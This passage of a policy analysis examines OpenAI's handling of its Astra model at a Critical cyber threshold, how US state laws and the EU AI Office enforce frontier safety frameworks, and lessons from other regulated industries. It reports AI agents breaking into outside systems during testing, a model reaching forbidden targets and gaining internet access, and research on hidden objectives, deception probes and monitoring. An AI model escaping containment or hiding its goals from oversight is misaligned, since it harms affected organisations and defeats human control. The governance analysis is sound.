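### Old safeguards, applied more widely

OpenAI could move this fast partly because nearly every kind of safeguard it used for Astra was already in the framework as an example for High.

| Safeguard | In the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did for Astra |
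|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Example for High | Trained the model to refuse more robustly. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol |
| Monitoring users | Example for High | Gave its monitoring more context about high-risk users, and made the model refuse more of their requests |
| Limited access | Example for High | Opened the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first |
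| Isolation during training and testing | Example for High | Required stronger isolation, meant to keep a single breach from opening the way to the internet |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning and actions | Example for High | From 7 August, monitored all of Astra's internal work with tools, and planned similar monitoring for customers' use |
| Time limit for responding to an alert | Mentioned without a figure | Told staff to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert was false |
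| Tests for a model that breaks out of its task | General red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour | Built a new test after the July break-in. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none |

The last three rows changed most after a model neared the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. After the break-in, it extended monitoring to all training and testing that involved tools for models at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August, it began monitoring everything else Astra did with tools.

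OpenAI could have written much of this into the framework in April 2025. It didn't need to know anything about Astra to write, for example, "For a Critical model, we will monitor all use of tools, including during training." That commitment would have let engineers start on the monitoring system early and let outsiders ask how the work was going.

Expense may be one reason why no such sentence existed. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and says that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly block customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A company has little reason to accept these expenses and disruptions before it must, though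 writing the safeguard down would have cost it almost nothing.

In OpenAI's defence, it learned some of what it needed to know from an actual failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the break-in showed why the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain a highly capable model. Someone writing in 2025 could have suspected this but had no case to cite.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

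OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra and continued the rest. On 18 August, it wrote that some of the model's training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. The two-week training pause was a response to the break-in, so it is unclear whether the framework's halt rule alone stopped any work.

OpenAI can argue that it kept its word, since the promised halt applies to a model that has reached Critical and the company made that finding only on 1 September. By then it had said that its safeguards must prevent attackers from using Astra against well-protected critical systems, and must detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

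However, in February OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as enough to bring in the safeguards for High. If it had applied the same principle to the halt in August, it would have had to stop development on 7 August until the standards for Critical existed. OpenAI published a list of security controls that day, but 11 days later it described stronger requirements that it had "defined and started implementing". Only the company knows when it considered the standards complete. The framework requires additional safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it does not otherwise specify what OpenAI must do when it is unsure whether a model reaches that threshold.

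A partial pause may also have been more useful than a complete one. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, isolated systems first, and it had to test the safeguards on Astra to find out whether they worked on a model that strong. A complete pause would have protected against the model but prevented those tests. A better rule might have allowed only safety work to continue, under stated conditions.

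OpenAI had also signed the EU code, which requires a high-level description of the safeguards for every tier. The public framework's entry for Critical describes a stop but no safeguards, so it probably would not meet that requirement by itself. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller document. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in late July the company had outlined how its practices fit the code.

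### A revision without a revised framework

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. The company's published reasons were that more capable models bring greater risks during internal development and that its standards must stay ahead of them. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the new text.

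IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news article, reports that a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear power industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

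In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In a post two days later, OpenAI described further internal safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. It also confirmed that it was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

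*OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a 1 December report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, describes OpenAI's proposal that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. The first test would be whether people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI's framework had no such demonstration ready for Astra.

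The document a commitment appears in affects who can enforce it. If the Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's framework under SB 53, California can hold the company to it, but not to a blog post about monitoring, unless the post was misleading. OpenAI could therefore reduce its monitoring more easily than it could remove a sentence from its framework.

### The readiness test applied to Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold was only partly measurable. For High, OpenAI had three tests with levels set in advance. Its definition of Critical used words such as "many" and "hardened", and it decided whether a model met that definition using benchmarks and expert judgement. This process identified Astra as Critical after about three and a half weeks, but it did not settle the argument about the models in the July break-in.

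The framework did not name the safeguards for Critical, so the case fails the second question outright.

OpenAI offered evidence that its safeguards worked, including the refusal rate and the test based on the break-in. But it ran those tests itself, and the framework had set no pass mark. A model that refuses 91.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts still complies with about one in 12, and OpenAI relied on other layers to catch those. It was still running a new round of red-teaming when it judged the safeguards sufficient. The September incident is another reason for caution, because it came less than five weeks after OpenAI had described its stronger network isolation.

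On the last question, the framework was clearer than SB 53 or the EU code because it specified a consequence that did not depend on whether OpenAI found the risk acceptable. In practice, the consequence was a partial pause, and OpenAI decided when it began, what it covered and when it ended.

This case cannot show how much the framework contributed. The break-in came just before the warning about Astra, and OpenAI might have done less without the embarrassment of a public failure. The laws' influence is equally hard to isolate, because neither SB 53 nor the code required the particular safeguards OpenAI chose. A pause of a few weeks also reveals little about whether the company would accept a year-long one.

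Biological weapons could be a harder case. OpenAI could extend its safeguards for High cyber capability to cover Critical, and test them against attacks on its own computers. Its Critical threshold for biology includes helping an expert create a new and highly dangerous pathogen, which nobody can safely do to test the safeguards. For that threshold, the framework also mainly requires OpenAI to halt until it has specified the safeguards.

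## Who can judge a framework inadequate, and what can they order?

In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. A complaint that the framework was too weak would have had little chance in California. The EU code distinguishes these two complaints in Measure 1.3 of its safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues. A signatory's review of its framework must cover "adherence", whether the company did what it wrote, and "adequacy", whether what it wrote is appropriate for the risks of its models. If the company has departed from its framework and might do so again, it must plan how to put this right.

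The company does both parts of this review itself. The powers each law gives its enforcers determine whether anyone else can reach a different conclusion and act on it.

### Two questions for each enforcer

Of the two developers with the same untested filter against requests for help with pathogens, the first promised a month of outside testing and skipped it, so it failed to adhere to its own framework. The second promised only safeguards in proportion to the risk. It has arguably kept that promise, so any complaint must be about whether its framework is adequate.

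| Enforcer | Did the developer keep to its framework? | Is the framework good enough? | What can the enforcer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | May ask | May ask only whether the document covers the ten subjects, counts as a framework at all and is not misleading | Sue for a penalty |
| New York's Attorney General | May ask | The same, and whether the framework is detailed enough | Sue for a penalty |
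| New York's new office, DIGIT | May collect information that helps to answer this | Can probably decide only what the framework must disclose | Make rules on reporting and publication |
| The EU's AI Office | May ask | May ask, because the code requires a state-of-the-art framework and appropriate criteria, and Article 55 applies whatever the framework contains | Demand information and access, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and propose fines |

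Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the Act does not provide for an order to repair a filter or withdraw a model. The Attorney General could try California's general unfair competition law, which lets courts order companies to stop unlawful business practices. A court might then order the first developer to finish the month of testing it promised, but the second developer would have no unlawful practice to stop.

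A settlement could require more of a developer than a judgment would. American attorneys general often settle cases on terms stricter than the law they sued under, so the developer might end up with a better framework. But the state needs a plausible breach to get a settlement, and a vague framework gives it fewer breaches to allege.

### How the AI Office's powers work

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

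The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office could ask the second developer when it last tested its filter, who tested it and how often the testers got past it. California's Attorney General would normally have to open an investigation to get the same answers.

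The second step is to evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must first consult the AI Board. It may then evaluate a model either because the information it received was insufficient to assess compliance or because it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* by Christoph (2026), it can also request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

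Access can be useless if it is slow or partial. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission's decision to specify the tools, components and time limit for access, and allows it to set a minimum speed. At one test a minute, 10,000 attempts to get past a filter would take almost a week. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

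The third step is to request measures, and here the wording has an odd gap. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of request:

1. measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
2. safeguards, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk
3. restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The first item covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. So if the second developer's answers are unsatisfactory, the Office cannot use that item to order a better filter. It can order one only after evaluating the model and finding a serious concern.

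The third item has no such condition. On paper, the Office could withdraw a model after less investigation than it needs to require a filter, as long as withdrawal was "necessary and appropriate". A provider would surely argue in court that withdrawing an unevaluated model was disproportionate, and it would have a good case. In practice, the Office probably needs an evaluation before it can do much about a weak safeguard.

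The Office may also take a more cooperative route and open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies settle investigations similarly. The power to make commitments binding is probably the most promising one for improving a vague framework. The second developer, for example, could offer a month of outside testing. If the Commission made that commitment binding, it would be enforceable even though the developer had chosen to leave it out of its framework.

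### What a breach can cost

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million, far more than SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

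Article 101 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets one maximum fine for all four kinds of breach, and Mondaq also describes a single maximum. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 per cent or EUR 7.5 million, for refusing information or access. The difference matters because a lower fine for refusing would give a provider with something to hide a reason to refuse.

A breach of Article 55 is a breach of the Act, so the Commission can fine a provider for inadequate safeguards even though it cannot simply order the provider to comply with that article. It would have to send the provider its preliminary findings, consider the reply and be ready to defend the decision in the EU's courts. It would also have to show that the safeguards fell short of a duty that sets no numerical threshold. If the provider has signed the code, the Commission could cite the code and the company's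 own criteria. Meta has not signed, so the Commission would have to rely on the article's wording or on what other companies do.

### What the AI Office has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At the end of July, officials had not decided whether to follow up formally.

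The EU sent its first requests for information within a month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and Mätzler to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The other covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring. The Commission has not named the companies that received the second set, but Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) says they reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies reportedly had to explain which safeguards stop their models from taking unsanctioned actions, and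 how they respond when a model breaks out of containment.

Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes the same distinction in the AI Act's rules on certain AI systems. The 2024 text of Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and requires the provider to supply the information, and Mondaq calls requests for information legally binding. A provider that relied on the title to stay silent would therefore take a considerable risk.

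In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen spoke about the Office's requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent the requests because it considered the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Virkkunen was probably referring to the August requests, since she listed the same subjects.

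The Commission contacted both companies again in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern whether the companies' practices were adequate, not only whether the companies had followed them.

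As of early December 2026, the Commission has taken only the first formal step and does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a corrective measure, a binding commitment or a fine under these powers.

Some politicians think this is too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Office is small for the job. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and the evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Christoph cites Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser and can ask the Scientific Panel for help with a difficult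 evaluation.

Four months is not long by the Commission's own standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and first fined the company two years later. A similar timetable would be much harder to defend for a frontier model, because its developer might replace it several times before the Commission reached a decision.

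### Models that nobody has released

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act even applies to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and the agents broke in during a test.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official, in Italian, as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. This is a sensible policy, since the people whose systems a model attacks do not care whether the developer had planned to release it. It is less secure as a reading of the Act. The exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory,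 and this was not one.

The Commission can also point out that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development, and that a provider whose model is already on the market must still meet its duties for that model while running further tests. The exclusion causes the most difficulty with a new model that only the provider's staff have used.

On the official's reading, the Office can act on a missing safeguard only once the model is on the market or has caused trouble outside the company, not in the months before, when the developer still has time to build the safeguard. The code covers those months, because Measure 4.2 applies to development and internal use. But breaking the code is not in itself breaking the law, so the Office would be relying largely on the company's wish to remain a signatory in good standing. California's SB 53 is clearer because it expressly covers risks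 from internal use, although it leaves the company to decide what to do about them.

### The code's external evaluators

People outside both the company and government can also check the company's models and safeguards. The EU code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and in testing models, and be able to keep information secure. The company must give them enough access, information and time.

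Appendix 3.5 lets a company go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked early enough and could not find anybody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

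The second exception is partly reasonable, because some tests for biological risk need people with rare skills and security clearance, and a shortage of such people could otherwise block a release indefinitely. But Christoph says very few evaluators are qualified for frontier models. If five developers want a biosecurity team in the same month and only two teams exist, three developers could legitimately use the exception. The extra uncertainty should make them more cautious, but each developer decides how much more cautious to be.

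Even when evaluators take part, they test the model but do not decide whether the result is acceptable. Their methods must be at least state of the art, a standard the company does not write itself. But if they find that a model helps novices complete four of six steps towards a pathogen, and the company's own criteria set the limit at five, the company can conclude that the risk is acceptable. The code gives the evaluators no veto, even if they think four is far too many. The AI Office does receive their report with the Model Report, which gives the Office a reason to ask why the limit was five.

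### Auditors in Illinois and California

An auditor examines the company more than the model. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. SB 53 does not include such audits, and New York removed them from the RAISE Act before the act took effect.

The value of such an audit depends on what the auditor checks the company's conduct against. If it is the company's own framework, the first developer in the filter example fails because it skipped the testing it had promised, while the second passes. The second developer's customers may then take the clean audit as evidence that the filter works, although the auditor has confirmed only that the company did the little it had promised. An audit against the statute would give the same result where the statute names no safeguard of its own, as in California and New York.

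Such audits would still be useful. An auditor who reads internal records can see whether a company carried out a promised test, which outsiders normally cannot. An auditor could also report that a promise is too vague to check, which would push the second developer to write a better one. The audits would mainly check whether developers follow their frameworks and would help only slightly to make those frameworks adequate, and they do not start until 2028.

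California took up the question of auditors in September 2026, with SB 813 and AB 1405. Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 version of SB 813 relied on private bodies that the Attorney General would approve. Each would write its own safety standards and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage.

In that design, the certifying body sets the standard, so a developer could not pass simply by promising little. The Attorney General would also review each body's plan before approving it. The danger is that developers would choose the body with the easiest standards. If one body required a month of attacks on a filter and another required a day, the second would probably have more customers. The Attorney General could refuse or withdraw approval, but would first have to judge whether a day was enough, the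 technical question that the design leaves to the private bodies.

AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. Such rules can help stop an auditor from approving a company in which it has a financial interest. They do not set a standard for the audit, so an honest and independent auditor could still be checking a company against a framework the company wrote itself.

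### What tests can and cannot verify

Even better auditors and a larger AI Office might be unable to check some of the most important claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour cannot show that it has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same results as a model that never had one. More tests of the same kind do not solve this, because the concealing model can pass them too.

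The argument applies to claims that something is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often enough to show that a model has a capability, or how robust it is in a specified respect. For example, if a model takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, evaluators know it can do so without examining its internals.

One paper defines the "audit gap" as the difference between the access a law's claims assume and the access outside checkers have. It rates each law by whether independent checkers could close the gap. Article 55 of the AI Act gets an intermediate rating because special access arrangements could partly close the gap. SB 53 gets the worst rating because its claims about catastrophic risk assume access that outside checkers generally lack.

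The rating of SB 53 seems too harsh as a description of the law. The statute requires a developer to describe how it manages the risk of a model getting around its oversight, not to prove that the model has no goal of doing so. Seth and Sankarapu say they are rating what anyone can verify, not what satisfies the law. That makes their point a fair warning to readers of frameworks and transparency reports, who may take a statement that tests found nothing as proof that there was nothing to find.

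Their rating of the EU may already be slightly out of date. It is based on the access outside testers had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, but the AI Office can now demand access under Article 92. If "technical means" includes access to a model's internal activity, the Office could use methods that voluntary testers could not.

One such method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In an experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe would flag at least 95 of those, along with about 1,000 honest answers. An investigator would have some 1,100 answers to read instead of 100,000, but fewer than one in ten would be deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu say that methods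 for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

In their November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask for the capacity to verify what providers declare, a more achievable goal. Inspectors can compare a declaration about computing with records from data centres, and they can repeat an evaluation if they have the model and the test. Neither check requires a breakthrough in reading a model's objectives. The organisations also ask the Commission to be ready to use its other powers after the requests for information, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

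This capacity would strengthen adherence checks most. If a provider reported that its filter stopped 99 per cent of attacks, the Office could test the filter and find that it stopped only 80 per cent. Deciding whether 80 per cent was adequate would still take judgement, but the Office and the provider would be working from an accurate figure.

### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Supporters of the state laws can reply that this criticism expects too much too soon, because legislators cannot write a good standard for a filter until they know which filters companies use, how those filters fail and what they cost. Compulsory disclosure supplies some of that evidence. Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve frameworks only because the companies had published them. Anyone who read OpenAI's framework before August 2026 could see that it listed no safeguards for a Critical model.

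From January 2027, SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it learns of, and the Attorney General to do the same for whistleblower reports. After several years, legislators could use these summaries to see which failures recur, and so which safeguards to write into law.

This is a good argument for disclosure, but it depends on companies having to disclose the right things. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, so California's first summary does not have to include the most informative failure of 2026. A framework also shows what a company intends to do, which is poor evidence of what works. To learn what works, a legislator would need results from safeguard tests, including the failures, from several companies that measured them in the same way.

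The AI Office is better placed to collect such results because it can ask every provider the same questions and fine those that give misleading answers. But under the Act's confidentiality rules, Californian legislators could learn from the answers only if the Commission published a summary that included the figures without the companies' secrets. The Commission does not appear to have done so yet.

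## When has leaving safety rules to industry worked?

Food processors, chemical users, banks, oil companies and aircraft makers wrote many of their own safety rules, under government supervision, before frontier AI developers did. Researchers and official inquiries have examined the results.

### When a planning rule suits the problem

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that requiring firms to plan for risks is suitable when those risks differ from firm to firm and are hard to measure. If a regulator can measure the harm cheaply, it should set a limit and let firms find the cheapest way to meet it. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can work out which equipment or method they should all use. A planning rule makes most sense when the regulator can do neither, because firms then know much more about their own risks than officials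 could learn.

Knowing more does not give a firm a reason to plan well. Suppose that planning has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a change that would save a firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan without being told to if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator makes firms carry out whatever they find, and there is also a 10 per cent chance of finding a measure that would cost the firm $2 million and benefit only the public. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 plus the cost of planning, so it is better off not planning.

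A duty to follow a plan can therefore discourage thorough planning. Coglianese and Lazer think firms usually have too little reason to plan or to follow their plans, so the regulator must enforce both. The regulator then needs enough expertise and data to judge whether a plan fits the risk. Otherwise, firms will write plans that keep their own costs down.

SB 53 seems to have this problem, because a developer that searches hard for expensive safeguards and promises to use them takes on duties that a competitor can avoid by searching less. The penalty does little to correct this. If the Attorney General had an even chance of detecting a breach, the expected fine would be at most $500,000, half the $1 million maximum, and a frontier developer would probably lose much more by delaying a release for a month.

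### Principles that harden into rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to frontier AI. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and making most of them more specific later.

| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| How specific should a requirement be at most? | How well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear what would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely firms' interests match the public's |
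| Who should write the details? | Who has the expertise and information, how often the details need updating and how hard that is, whose interests match the public's, and whether a higher authority can supervise the writer |

Schuett and colleagues think rules on reporting can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know. But they would keep duties on capability thresholds and misuse abstract for now, though a standard could set an objective such as a level of resistance to jailbreaking.

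Their proposal also depends on strong supervision. Regulators and outside bodies would closely monitor how developers applied the principles, perhaps with some officials working permanently in developers' offices, and governments would urgently build up expertise. This assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The assumption is plausible, since finding a hole in a filter is easier than designing the filter, but it does not help where the law gives nobody the power to judge those practices.

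Under the proposal, the principles should harden "as best practices emerge and regulators build up capacity". It sets no date or test for either condition, so people could disagree indefinitely about whether they had been met. By late 2026, practice had partly matured. OpenAI, for example, handled its Astra model mostly with kinds of safeguard it had listed more than a year earlier. Regulators, however, still had little capacity.

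Meanwhile, some rules had become softer. Drafters removed a minimum security level from the EU code, and New York's legislators dropped their ban on unreasonably risky releases. Softening rules is not always a mistake. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulators began with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But those regulators had decades of experience with the rules they were loosening.

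### Where regulators could count the harm

In the late 1990s, American meat and poultry plants had to adopt a planning system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Under HACCP, a firm identifies each point in its process where it can control contamination, sets a limit there, monitors it, and records what it does when something goes wrong. A plant that cooks chicken might set a minimum temperature for its ovens.

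The early results were encouraging. Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella in inspected meat fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. But many of the firms' plans were poor. In 2000 and 2001, the Department of Agriculture examined 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly all because the firm had not fully analysed its hazards.

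One possible reason meat became safer anyway is that the department also tested it against limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, so firms with weak plans still risked failing a test. This makes HACCP better evidence for combining plans with measured results than for planning alone.

Several states used planning rules to reduce the use of toxic chemicals. Massachusetts required heavy users to study how they could use less, but left them free to ignore their own plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of the facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because wasted chemicals cost them money. The state reported an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions between 1990 and 1999. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states, which had no comparable law.

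Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, provides a better test by following just over 31,000 US manufacturing plants, including plants in 14 states that adopted such laws in the 1990s. Plants covered by the laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. The extra reduction was roughly 30 per cent, and it faded after about six years. Firms may have found the cheap improvements first and had less to gain from each new plan.

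The plants reported these releases themselves, which weakens the evidence somewhat. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of programme, notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. A plant that had been hiding pollution might report more once regulators could check its figures.

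### Where understating risk paid

German banks had a much stronger reason to misreport. From 2007 they could use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they had to hold. Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses if borrowers do not repay. It is expensive, so a bank could save money by rating its borrowers as safer than they were. Supervisors had to approve the model behind a bank's estimates before the bank could use it.

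*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied the results using data on individual loans. It found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that the banks with the most to gain did so more. An earlier working paper by Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated. If a bank predicted that 2% of borrowers would default, for example, 2.5% to 3% did, so the bank had missed up to a third of the defaults.

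The working paper also found that banks charged higher interest on loans covered by their own models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had told the regulator. Neither the supervisors' approval of the models nor plentiful data prevented banks from underreporting risk. But the data let researchers expose this later, because borrowers default often enough that anyone with the records can compare forecasts with results.

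### Where the regulator could say no

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that government inspections had been too superficial to be much use in assessing the platform's safety management. Responsibility for offshore safety then passed to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

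According to HSE, Cullen's central recommendation was that the operator or owner of each installation should prepare a "safety case" and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The operator chooses how to control the major hazards, but the regulator can reject the operator's argument that they are under control. Hudson explains in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* that operating an installation without an approved safety case would be an offence after November 1995. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, companies submitted all but one of 215 safety cases on time, and the other arrived a day late.

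No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British platform since. That is only weak evidence for the regime, because such disasters were rare before it too. HSE also learned that accepting a good safety case was not enough. When it inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found poorly maintained safety equipment on many of them. It found this because it kept inspecting platforms after accepting their safety cases.

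The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX went badly wrong even though the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to refuse approval. The FAA had long allowed approved Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing equipped the aircraft with new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

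The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators had already concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

Boeing also had a financial reason to make the MCAS software seem minor. The committee found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

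Delegated certification had a good record before the 737 MAX, and flying became extremely safe during the decades when the FAA used it. But the FAA delegated so much of the checking of the MAX that it no longer knew what it should reject.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | Could the regulator reject a plan? | Could anyone observe the harm often enough to learn from it? | Did firms gain by understating the risk? |
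|---|---|---|---|
| Meat and poultry | Yes, but usually long after the firm had started using it | Yes, by testing the meat | Somewhat, because illness was hard to trace to a plant |
| Toxic chemicals (Massachusetts) | A state-authorised planner had to certify it | Yes, though firms reported their own releases | Less, because using fewer chemicals could save money |
| German banks | Yes, supervisors approved the models | Yes, but only after borrowers defaulted | Yes, because they could hold less capital |
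| British offshore platforms | Yes, before operation | Not disasters, but leaks and poor maintenance | Yes, though an explosion would also cost them the platform |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, but it knew too little about MCAS | Not before the first crash | Yes, because they could avoid extra pilot training |

Five cases cannot prove a general rule, and the industries differ in many ways. Still, the formal power to reject plans did not protect the public when regulators could not see the flaws in those plans, as happened with the banks and Boeing. Delegation worked better where firms had their own reasons to reduce the harm, or where someone outside the firm kept measuring it.

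### Few firms

Delegation is more likely to work when there are few developers, as there are in frontier AI, provided somebody reviews their plans. Officials in the two largest American meat inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review every HACCP plan in their areas. HSE, by contrast, assessed more than 200 safety cases in about two and a half years. The EU code's safety chapter is likely to cover fifteen providers at most, so a well-staffed regulator could read every framework closely before a major release. None of the three AI laws requires a regulator to approve frameworks before release.

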